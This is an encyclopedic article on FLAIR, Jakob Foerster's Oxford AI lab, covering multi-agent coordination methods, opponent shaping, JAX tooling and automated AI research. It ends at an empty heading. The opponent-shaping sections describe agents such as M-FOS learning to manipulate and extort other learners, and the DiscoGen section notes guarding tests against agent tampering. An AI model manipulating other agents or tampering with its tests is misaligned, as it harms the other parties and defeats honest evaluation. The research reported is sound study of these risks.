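# FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research at Oxford: founding, work, people and merger into BOLD

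## Jakob Foerster's route to an Oxford lab, up to 2021

FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, was a research group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. Jakob Foerster, a German machine-learning researcher, set it up after joining the department in autumn 2021. Its best-known work was on learning agents that have to cooperate, compete or otherwise interact. In June 2026 Foerster announced that FLAIR was joining four other groups in the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026) describes BOLD as a government-backed laboratory spanning several universities and led by Foerster.

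### From neuroscience to machine learning

Foerster worked in other fields before machine learning. The publication list on Foerster's personal website starts with a 2011 paper on birdsong, which used temperature to separate the roles of the forebrain and brainstem in singing and breathing. The next is a 2015 paper in *Nature* on how bats' brains encode head direction in three dimensions.

Besides this research, Foerster earned a physics degree at Cambridge, spent an exchange at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked as an analyst at Goldman Sachs and as a product manager at Google from 2012 to 2015. The Google dates may be unreliable, because they come from The Org's *Jakob Foerster*, a business directory entry that also lists him as an associate professor at Oxford from October 2015, six years too early. His official biography, the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster*,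 says he joined the engineering department in autumn 2021. WhiRL, Shimon Whiteson's reinforcement learning group in Oxford's Department of Computer Science, lists him among its doctoral students, so October 2015 is probably when he began his doctorate (DPhil).

Foerster's website points would-be applicants to the "cold email that started my career in ML", which he sent to Nando de Freitas, a machine-learning researcher who in 2016 had posts at both Oxford and Google DeepMind. De Freitas later co-wrote the first two machine-learning papers on Foerster's list. Strawn (2022) records in *Learning for Collaboration, Not Competition with Jakob Foerster* that Whiteson was Foerster's supervisor, and the two later worked together again in BOLD.

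In a 2023 interview for the podcast TalkRL, Foerster said he chose his subject by looking for a gap. Deep reinforcement learning was just becoming popular, and researchers had not yet noticed that putting several learning agents together was a problem worth studying.

### One learner, then several

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. It tries to maximise the return, a running total of rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

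$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,u)$ of the return from taking action $u$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Deep reinforcement learning stores these estimates in a neural network, because most interesting problems have too many states for a table.

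All this works best when the agent's surroundings don't change while it learns. A second learning agent is part of those surroundings, and its behaviour keeps changing, so an action that worked before may later fail for reasons the first agent cannot see. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Deep Q-learning normally saves old experience and trains on it repeatedly, but in their 2016 experiments Foerster and his co-authors had to switch this off because the other agents no longer behaved as they had in the saved episodes. The same four people had already run into this problem in an earlier paper, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016).

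Even if all the agents' learning converges, it can converge to different outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is one, and so is everyone driving on the right. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Constant betrayal by both is an equilibrium, and so is tit for tat, where each copies the other's last move and both end up cooperating. The problem of choosing among such outcomes is called equilibrium selection. Foerster told TalkRL that agents trained alongside each other in the ordinary way end up always betraying each other, which is bad for both.

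This problem mostly doesn't arise in two kinds of game. If one designer controls a whole cooperating team, the designer can look for the best joint policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy will do, because no opponent can beat it on average. Chess, Go and two-player poker are of this second kind, which helps explain why self-play, or training agents against copies of themselves, had worked so well in them. Foerster mostly studied games outside these two kinds.

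### What the DPhil contributed

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set agents tasks that required them to share information, and gave them a channel but no code to use on it. One task is based on a riddle in which a warden keeps prisoners in separate cells and each day takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may also declare that everyone has now visited the room. All the prisoners go free if the declaration is true and are killed if it is false. In the computer version, the switch is a one-bit message, and the reward is 1 for a correct declaration and −1 for a wrong one. Even with only four prisoners and ten days, the search space for a single agent contains $4^{88{,}572}$ policies.

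Such codes are hard to learn because a sender who happens on a useful signal gets no reward if the receiver ignores or misreads it, and so gives the signal up. The paper's simpler method treated messages as actions to be learned by trial and error. Its more inventive method, differentiable inter-agent learning, let the agents exchange continuous numbers during training, so that the receiver's error could be sent back through the channel and used to adjust the sender's messages. After training, the agents sent only on-or-off signals.

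With four prisoners, this second method beat every alternative when all agents shared one network. Agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate. With three prisoners, the researchers could work out the code the agents had invented. From the third day on, the position of the switch showed the next visitor whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room.

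Foerster told TalkRL that he had expected interaction between agents, especially language, to be the route to intelligent machines. By 2023 he thought that training large models on human text had proved a faster route, though perhaps not one that leads far beyond human ability.

The other DPhil paper to single out deals with credit. When a team shares one reward, an individual agent cannot easily tell whether it helped. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this with a "critic", a network that sees the whole situation during training and estimates how well the team will do. The agents themselves see only their own surroundings, and after training they act without the critic. For each agent, the critic compares what the team actually did with what that agent might have done instead, while everyone else's actions stay the same.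 Write $q(v)$ for the return that the critic expects if the agent takes action $v$, and $p(v)$ for the probability that the agent's policy chooses $v$. The credit for the action $u$ that the agent really took is then

$$\text{credit}(u) = q(u) - \sum_{v} p(v)\, q(v)$$

The sum is the average return over the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 10 if a soldier fires and 4 if it retreats, and the soldier does each half the time. The average is 7, so firing gets a credit of +3 and retreating gets −3, regardless of how well the rest of the team is doing.

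The tests used small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit and seeing only as far as a weapon can reach. In fights between teams of five marines, the method won 81% of the time on average, against 63% and 58% for two versions of agents that learned independently. A critic that saw the whole game but didn't use the counterfactual comparison reached 71%, so the comparison seems to have added about ten points. The method did less well with mixed units. On a map with two dragoons and three zealots, it won 47% of the time, more than the other learning methods but less than a simple hand-written script, which won 63%. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018 and won the Outstanding Student Paper Award.

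Foerster interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind during his doctorate. His internship at OpenAI led to LOLA (2018), a method for training agents to anticipate how their actions will change another agent's learning. FLAIR later developed the method much further. At DeepMind, Foerster began training agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found the problem he would work on for the next few years.

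### Facebook and the problem of strangers

The agents that Foerster trained on Hanabi at DeepMind scored very well with their own teammates. But two runs of the same training program could produce teams that were unable to play with each other, because each had invented a private code. Foerster had begun his DPhil by trying to make agents invent codes, and now those codes were an obstacle.

Foerster continued to work on the problem at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in California, where he was a research scientist from February 2019, according to The Org. A biography attached to Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, dates the zero-shot coordination setting to his time there. In this setting, an agent must cooperate at the first meeting with a partner it has neither trained with nor made agreements with. Foerster told TalkRL that he chose not to solve the problem by training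 on records of human games, because he wanted to find out what kind of learning makes coordination possible without such data.

The setting assumes that the partner is a stranger who is also preparing to meet strangers. For example, several firms might be building self-driving cars that will meet on the road every day. The firms cannot agree in advance on what each car should do in every situation, but they could agree on a training method. The problem is to work out which method they should choose.

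Foerster's lever game turns the question into a simple calculation. Two players face the same ten levers, and each must choose one without talking to the other. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both pick the same one. The levers have no numbers or agreed order, so the players can tell them apart only by their point values.

A pair trained together by self-play settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1 point every time. If each player instead meets a stranger trained in another pair, their choices match with probability 1/9, so the expected score is about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9 for certain, eight times as much. Strangers would do even worse if all ten levers were worth the full point, since they could then expect only 0.1. Taking a tenth of a point off one lever helps them because it makes that lever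 recognisable. Self-play never leads to the odd lever because it maximises the score a team gets with itself.

### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned the idea into a training method; Foerster was joint first author. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return, $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play looks for

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

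where each $\phi$ is a relabelling of the game that changes nothing of substance, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. During training the agent therefore meets a version of its partner with the labels shuffled. A habit like "always pull the third lever" stops paying, because the partner's third lever could be any of the nine. The odd lever survives every shuffle. The paper also proves that, if no shared labels exist, two designers who both use Other-Play have no reason to switch to another method, and that no other arrangement stable in this sense pays more.

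The serious test was Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. They can use a limited supply of hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand, and a few wrong plays end the game. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so each agent trained with its own random recolouring of the deck.

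Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point, then paired agents from different runs, a test called cross-play. Agents from the best existing self-play method averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, a player used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" while the partner took it to mean "play your second". Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 15.32. A simpler change, giving the agents the extra task of predicting which of their cards were playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play. The two together reached 22.07.

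The researchers also recruited twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. In twenty comparisons of games played with the same deck, Other-Play scored higher in fifteen, tied in two and scored lower in three. With so few players, the result was preliminary, as the paper says. Of the games with the Other-Play agent, 45% ended early because of too many mistakes. In an earlier study by other researchers, a hand-written program had scored about 15 points with human partners.

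Other-Play has two weaknesses. It needs the game's symmetries as input, and it blocks only private codes that depend on labels. Agents can still learn a code in which a hint of *any* colour means "play your fifth card", because recolouring doesn't change it. One of the Other-Play agents in the experiment had learned this code.

### Off-Belief Learning

The next method targeted private codes themselves. On TalkRL, Foerster called it "exactly the opposite of learning to communicate". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from a distinction between what a hint shows and what it suggests. If a partner points out that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green. But a player who concludes that the card is also safe to play is relying on an inference about the partner's habits, and a stranger may have different habits.

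An agent trained by Off-Belief Learning interprets the past as if everyone had been following some fixed policy $\pi_0$, while it expects everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. To value a situation, the agent goes through each way $h$ in which the hidden facts could stand and takes an average:

$$\text{value} = \sum_{h} p_0(h)\, v_1(h)$$

Here $p_0(h)$ is the probability of $h$ given what the agent has seen, assuming $\pi_0$ produced all the moves so far, and $v_1(h)$ is the expected return from $h$ if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from then on. If $\pi_0$ is random play, the partner's choice of hint reveals nothing about their thinking, so the agent learns only the grounded fact. In Hanabi, the program applies the formula by repeatedly dealing itself an imaginary hand that fits the evidence, playing the next few moves from there and learning from the result.

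A toy game in the paper shows why past and future need separate treatment. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light for Bob, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet himself, or quit for 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for both of them by guessing right, loses 10 by guessing wrong, and can also quit. Self-play pairs used the light, but "on" meant one animal in half of the runs and the other animal in the rest, so agents from different runs scored +10 or −10 together, depending on whether they read the light the same way. Agents quit if they assumed a random partner throughout, since a random Bob would not use anything they showed him. Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and reliably scored +5, because they gave the light no meaning but expected Bob to act on what he saw.

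Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure leads to a single policy for any given $\pi_0$ and a fixed setting for how much randomness the policy keeps, so two people who run it separately should arrive at the same one. The procedure can then run again with the resulting policy as the new $\pi_0$. At the second level, agents assume that past hints came from sensible players, and some shared conventions return in a form that others can work out for themselves. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. "Clone Bot" is a network trained to imitate human play in games from an online board game site.

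| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score shows how much conventions add. Agents that read every hint literally still get almost 21 points out of 25, about three fewer than the best teams. By level 4 the agents had closed nearly all of that gap, and they lost only a third of a point when paired with agents they hadn't trained with. The last column is weaker evidence, because Clone Bot is a stand-in for people and the paper, unlike the Other-Play study, reports no games with live players.

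Another limit is that the proof of a single outcome holds only for games in which players take turns. Simultaneous moves must be put in an artificial order, and a different order may produce a different policy. Unlike people, these agents also cannot adjust to each other or make up conventions during a game.

Cross-play is a lenient test, since both agents come from the same program even though they have not trained together. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, when *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* examined how well such methods hold up when implementations differ. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, from the same year, presents a new variant of Other-Play.

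### Toronto announced, Oxford taken up

Foerster was due to be in Canada by the time *Off-Belief Learning* came out in March 2021. The University of Toronto had announced in *U of T, Vector Institute woo rising stars in machine learning field* that he would join its Scarborough campus in autumn 2020 as an assistant professor of computer and mathematical sciences, with a second appointment at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre affiliated with the university. In it, Foerster said he wanted a place with "capacity to think long-term" and looked forward to supervising students. The speaker's biography for his talk *Zero-Shot (Human-AI) Coordination (in Hanabi) and Ridge Rider* gives the same plan, with a start in the academic year 2020/21. It says that he will stay at Facebook until the move, and mentions an AI chair that CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, awarded him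 in 2019.

Short biographies of Foerster leave out Toronto. Strawn's, from January 2022, mentions only his doctorate, Facebook and Oxford, while the University of Oxford's mentions the Canadian chair but not the university. Neither explains the change of plan, and it is unclear whether Foerster ever formally took up the Toronto post. *Off-Belief Learning* lists only Facebook AI Research as his affiliation, so he had probably not moved by the spring of 2021.

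That autumn Foerster started as an associate professor in engineering at Oxford, attached to St Anne's College. He had done his DPhil in the university's computer science department. In September 2024 he returned part-time to Facebook's laboratory.

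## What the lab worked on, 2021 to 2026

Foerster's Hanabi research dealt with players who share a goal. At Oxford his group also returned to agents whose interests conflict, and to LOLA, the method from his internship at OpenAI. LOLA and its successors are forms of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how other agents learn.

### Steering another learner

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses nothing and the other player loses 3.

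Betrayal scores one point more than cooperation in any given round, whatever the other player does. Cooperation raises a player's total score only if it makes the other player more cooperative later. A plain learner treats the other player's policy as fixed, and early in training that policy is close to random, so cooperating brings little reward. Both learners drift towards constant betrayal and stay there because it is an equilibrium.

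A LOLA agent includes the other player's next learning step in its calculation. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the numbers that define the two policies. In this game each policy needs only five: the probability of cooperating on the first move, and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. If $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the players' expected returns, a plain learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. LOLA instead raises

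$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step that agent 2 will take if it is a plain learner: a move of size $\eta$ in the direction that most improves its own return. That direction depends on $\theta^1$, so agent 1 can change its own policy in order to change what agent 2 learns. For small steps this adds one term to the ordinary learning rule:

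$$\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first factor measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy shifts, and the second measures how much agent 1 can influence that shift. If agent 1 responds to cooperation with cooperation, agent 2 does best by learning to cooperate, which benefits agent 1.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of plain learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly what they would have scored by always betraying each other. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and the probability that they played tit for tat was 81%, against 20.8% for plain learners. The LOLA average fell to −1.17 when the agents had to estimate the formula from sampled games. Foerster and his co-authors also tried the Coin Game, in which two players on a small grid earn a point for any coin they take, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes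 a coin of that player's colour. Plain learners took coins of both colours without preference. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or 60% if they had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves.

LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes its opponent is a plain learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022), which Foerster co-wrote, calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. This can hurt both agents in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each loses 100 points if they crash. A pair of LOLA agents averaged about −86, since each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

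*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) was the lab's main successor to LOLA. Its method, M-FOS, needs no formula for how the opponent learns. It treats each episode of the game as a single move in a larger game. At each move, the shaping agent looks at the policies both sides used in the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next. The two sides then play, the opponent updates by whatever rule it has, and the shaping agent's score for the episode becomes its reward for the move. After 100 moves, the larger game restarts with a new opponent. An ordinary optimiser gradually adjusts the shaping agent to raise its total score over all 100 episodes, so the agent can give up points early to gain more later.

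The table shows average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma, all from the M-FOS experiments.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner and plain learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and plain learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and plain learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

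The plain learner that played against M-FOS did worse than it would have by always betraying, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit for tat until its opponent became cooperative, then alternated between open betrayal and a subtler kind of extortion. The opponent never adapted fast enough to keep up. M-FOS had found by itself something close to the extortion strategies that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Such strategies make cooperation the opponent's best choice while giving the extortioner the larger share of the benefit.

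The win over LOLA in the table depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and his co-authors used both a genetic algorithm and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and their main results give whichever did better. Only the genetic version exploited LOLA, while the PPO version drew, scoring −1.03 against −1.02. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, the researchers first trained them against plain learners, then gradually replaced those with other M-FOS agents. In these simple games M-FOS could read the opponent's policy directly, but in the Coin Game it had only past play to go on.

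Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS into a single network, Shaper, that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. They tested it on a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and the mix they hold sets the odds of each action when they meet. Two plain learners playing each other scored 5.56 each, while Shaper scored 22.44 and its plain partner 21.49. Shaper did this by picking up most of the defect tokens early, which left its partner little to collect except cooperate tokens. But Shaper maximises only its own reward, and whether its partner benefits depends on the game. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, it gained at its partner's expense, scoring −0.1 to its partner's −2.8.

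Khan and colleagues also found a flaw in the Coin Game. The positions of players and coins often show who has just taken whose coin, so an agent with no memory could shape its opponent about as well as Shaper did. Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to remember and reciprocate what others do.

These methods need a great deal of play, because every trial of the larger game contains the opponent's whole course of learning. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified M-FOS that stores its estimates in a table. They proved an upper limit on the number of samples needed to get close to the best policy, and this limit grows exponentially with the size of the underlying game and the number of agents. A cleverer method might need fewer samples. Their experiments also showed exponential growth,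 though only in matching pennies, a game with two actions.

### Putting the game and the learner on one chip

Faster simulation makes this kind of research more affordable. In the traditional set-up, the game runs on a computer's main processor and the neural network on a graphics processor. The main processor computes what the agents see and sends it to the network, which sends back their actions. Each chip sits idle for part of the time while the other works. The main processor can also run only a modest number of games at once, whereas a graphics processor is designed to perform the same operation on thousands of numbers simultaneously.

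JAX removes both obstacles if researchers rewrite the game's rules as operations on arrays. One command then turns a function that advances a single game into one that advances thousands in step. The games and the network share the same memory, so no data has to move between chips, and JAX compiles the whole training loop into one program for the graphics processor. The same command can also run hundreds of complete training runs side by side, each with a different random starting point or different settings.

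*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis et al., 2023) applied this to games with several agents. Its library includes Hanabi, the Coin Game, a grid world based on the one used to test Shaper, and SMAX, a simplified rebuild of the StarCraft battles from Foerster's doctoral work. A single PPO training run was 14 times faster than with earlier software on a set of simple movement tasks, and up to 31 times faster on SMAX. The SMAX figure somewhat overstates JAX's speed advantage, because SMAX doesn't run the real StarCraft engine.

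The much larger speedup of 12,500 times applies to many training runs done at once. In a similar test with another algorithm, JaxMARL finished 1,024 runs in 198 seconds, while the older software took 70 minutes for one. That is about 21,500 times faster per run, but a researcher who needs only one run gets a much smaller speedup. JAX can be slower than the original software when it runs only one copy of a game. One movement task ran at 83,000 steps a second in the original software and 5,500 in JAX, but 10,000 copies in JAX reached a combined 40 million steps a second.

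The speed-up let a university lab run more tests. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning, half of which used only one test environment and another 30% only two. Their first comparison covered 16 tasks with ten runs of each, and PPO clearly outperformed the Q-learning methods. The speed-up was smaller for algorithms that store and reuse old experience, and JAX is poorly suited to games where the number of agents changes. Most of the library's games were copies or adaptations of existing ones, so it made research faster but added few new problems.

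Even once it became practical to train agents for billions of steps, they often stopped improving long before training ended. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found one cause. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of play and adjusts the policy to do better on that batch, while limiting how far the policy moves. Each batch gives only a noisy picture of what works, so if the policy moves too far in response, it jumps around a good solution without settling on it.

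They tested this explanation on simulated robots. When an agent had stalled, tightening the limit on policy changes made it improve again at once, and loosening the limit brought the stall back. Running more games in parallel helps because it makes each batch less noisy and changes the policy less for each step of experience.

The largest test used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the previous set-up, agents stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. With over a million parallel games, 512 times as many as before, they kept improving up to a trillion steps. This took 128 graphics processors, far beyond an ordinary university budget. Beukman did the work while at Google DeepMind, and part of the computing power came from a FLAIR project on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. The analysis covers only tasks with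 frequent rewards. More parallel games may not help in the same way when an agent must search for a long time before it gets a reward.

### Programs that look for learning methods

Fast training also makes it practical to search for learning methods automatically. A program proposes a method, trains an agent with it and uses the agent's score to choose the next method. Chris Lu, Foerster and others did this in a 2022 project, which produced the JAX training code that JaxMARL was modelled on. By 2024 they could use a language model to write the proposals.

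In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) looked for better ways to train a chatbot on human preferences. This training uses pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. A loss function computes a penalty from how likely the model is to give each answer, and training reduces the penalty. The researchers gave GPT-4 the code for several known loss functions, with their scores, and asked for a new one. If the new code passed basic checks, they used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model, scored the model on a set of conversations called MT-Bench and gave GPT-4 the score. They tried about 100 functions this way.

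They named their preferred result DiscoPOP. Let $\rho$ be how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training, and $\beta$ a fixed setting. The standard method, DPO, uses the penalty $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$. DiscoPOP mixes this with a second penalty:

$$(1-w)\,\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + w\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

The weight $w$ starts at one half and rises towards 1 as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. On MT-Bench, the test that had guided the search, DiscoPOP scored 7.916 out of 10, barely above DPO's 7.888. On a separate test, GPT-4 acted as judge and chose the DiscoPOP model's answers over its own 13.21% of the time, compared with 11.23% for the DPO model's. Both percentages have a standard error of about one point, so the advantage is uncertain. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO at summarising forum posts.

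Separate tests mattered because the function with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978, did worse than DPO on the second test. DiscoPOP failed to train properly when $\beta$ was far from 0.05, the only value used in the search. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) used a different method, learning a loss function on simulated robots and then transferring it to language models. Lu, who was at both FLAIR and the Japanese company Sakana AI, was one of three joint lead authors of the DiscoPOP paper, and Foerster was one of three joint advisers.

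Lu and Foerster also worked with Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia on a system meant to automate a whole research project. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version, which started from code templates written by people. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the developed system, which generates ideas, writes and runs the code for experiments, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews it. Chris Lu was one of that paper's four joint first authors.

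The team submitted three papers generated by the system to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where human reviewers gave them a tougher test than the system's own reviews could. One scored above the threshold for acceptance. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls it the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal peer review. Workshops set a lower bar than the main conference, whose standard none of the three papers met. The system could work only on problems that a computer can test. Critics worry that such papers will overload reviewers and reuse other people's ideas without credit. Sakana AI itself has called for clear norms on how to treat AI-generated research.

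Three papers are too few to measure how good such a system is, or to train a better one. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks. Each task gives an AI agent machine-learning code with parts blanked out, such as the loss function or the network design, and datasets to experiment on. The agent fills in the missing code, and DiscoGen uses it to train models on datasets the agent has never seen. DiscoGen also undoes any changes to the rest of the program so that the agent can't tamper with the test.

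For a field with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

$$2\cdot 3\cdot b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

The 2 is the number of kinds of starting code, and the 3 is the number of possible goals: performance, speed and energy use. The first bracket is the number of ways to blank out at least one part. The second is the number of ways to sort the datasets into practice, test and unused, with at least one each for practice and test. Across 14 fields this comes to about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The median field has about 60,000.

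Goldie and colleagues tested three open language models on a fixed selection of tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71% of attempts when one part was missing and 41% when all parts were missing. On the hidden datasets, all three models rated below the standard methods they were meant to improve on. The test left out the strongest commercial models, so its results are weak evidence about the limits of AI research agents in general.

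In a second experiment, another model rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times to try to improve its performance. The agent's rating on hidden datasets was 1,067 when each rewrite used a different task, compared with 965 when all 30 used the same task. In fields not used during the rewriting, the ratings were 1,024 and 983, a difference within the margin of error. Goldie, at Oxford, led the project, and Foerster, Whiteson and Roberta Raileanu of University College London supervised it jointly.

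### The bearing on AI safety

Much safety research is about whether an AI system does what its owner wants. But systems that each do what their owners want can still produce a result that no owner wants, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. The LOLA paper warned that failing to develop learning methods that produce reciprocity "would lead to disastrous outcomes" once artificial agents take part in society. The lab's related work on cooperation with strangers offers a practical check, because an agent that does well with copies of itself may still fail with people or with other companies' systems.

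Opponent shaping is also a form of manipulation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people could use it for good or ill, and argue that researchers should study it partly to prevent misuse. In the M-FOS experiments, two agents equally able to shape each other cooperated, while a shaping agent exploited a plain learner. This suggests that the danger is greatest when only one side can influence the other's learning.

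Automated discovery carries a different risk. The search that produced DiscoPOP could yield better ways to train models on human preferences, but Lu and his co-authors also call it a small step towards language models that improve their own code, which could lead to unintended behaviour. Goldie and colleagues list self-improving research agents among the uses of DiscoGen.

The main objection to drawing safety lessons from the cooperation work is that the games are small. They have two players, a few actions and fixed payoffs, and the opponent retrains after every episode. Today's language-model agents act through open-ended text, have habits learned from human writing, and mostly don't retrain between encounters. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) nevertheless uses M-FOS as a case study in how interacting AI agents might influence each other. The results it cites come from the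 prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, so the objection applies to them too.

There is better evidence that lessons about training methods carry over to language models. The loss function learned on simulated robots transferred to them. Beukman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khatri and others, which found that larger batches also raise the level that language models eventually reach in reinforcement learning. Neither result concerns cooperation, and a training method could carry over even if tit for tat did not.

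## Who worked at FLAIR, how it was run and who paid for it

Foerster was FLAIR's only professor. The other members were postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, along with master's students, interns and visitors who came for shorter periods.

Some people who co-wrote FLAIR's papers belonged to other groups, so counting every author would overestimate the lab's size. Akbir Khan, joint lead author of the Shaper paper, was a doctoral student at University College London (UCL), where the UCL DARK Lab lists him among its past members. WhiRL lists Benjamin Ellis, joint lead author of JaxMARL, among its doctoral students. Foerster told prospective visitors on his website that "FLAIR collaborates extremely broadly which is part of the fun!"

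### Members and supervisors

There is no reliable count of FLAIR's members at any date. The University of Oxford's *Job Description* for a postdoctoral post, from about 2023, describes the lab as two years old and "growing rapidly" but gives no figure. Personal and university web pages identify at least ten doctoral students whom Foerster supervised at some point between 2021 and 2026. The total is probably higher, since not every student has a web page.

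Seven of those ten also had a supervisor in another group. Alexander Goldie, who led the DiscoGen project, and Bidipta Sarkar, who has a page at WhiRL, both worked under Foerster and Whiteson. Anya Sims divided her doctorate between FLAIR and Yee Whye Teh's group in the statistics department. Francesco Capuano came in 2025 after working at the AI companies Hugging Face and Mistral, and his University of Oxford profile lists him in both FLAIR and Ingmar Posner's robotics group. Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda also supervised Alexander Rutherford. Jonathan Cook and Sam Coward were affiliated with the DARK Lab at UCL.

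FLAIR had so many shared students that it had no clear boundary. Some of the overlap was with Whiteson, who later joined Foerster in the merged lab, BOLD.

The group may have begun before Foerster moved to Oxford, as he had probably already started taking on students for a post in Canada. Timon Willi, one of FLAIR's early students, writes on his website that he was previously at the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto, where Foerster had been due to start in 2020.

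### Getting in

Foerster told outside applicants for a doctorate to apply twice. One application went to the Department of Engineering Science by early December and named him as supervisor. The other went by mid-January to AIMS, a doctoral training centre for autonomous intelligent machines and systems. EPSRC, the UK's research council for engineering and physical sciences, helps to fund the centre. Goldie and Jarek Liesen both joined FLAIR through AIMS.

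Oxford master's students and prospective visitors wrote to Foerster directly with a CV, dates and a research idea. He asked them to include a code in the subject line, different for each kind of request, to show that they had read the instructions. People with other questions could guarantee a reply by donating £10.42 to Wikipedia and attaching proof.

### What a postdoc did

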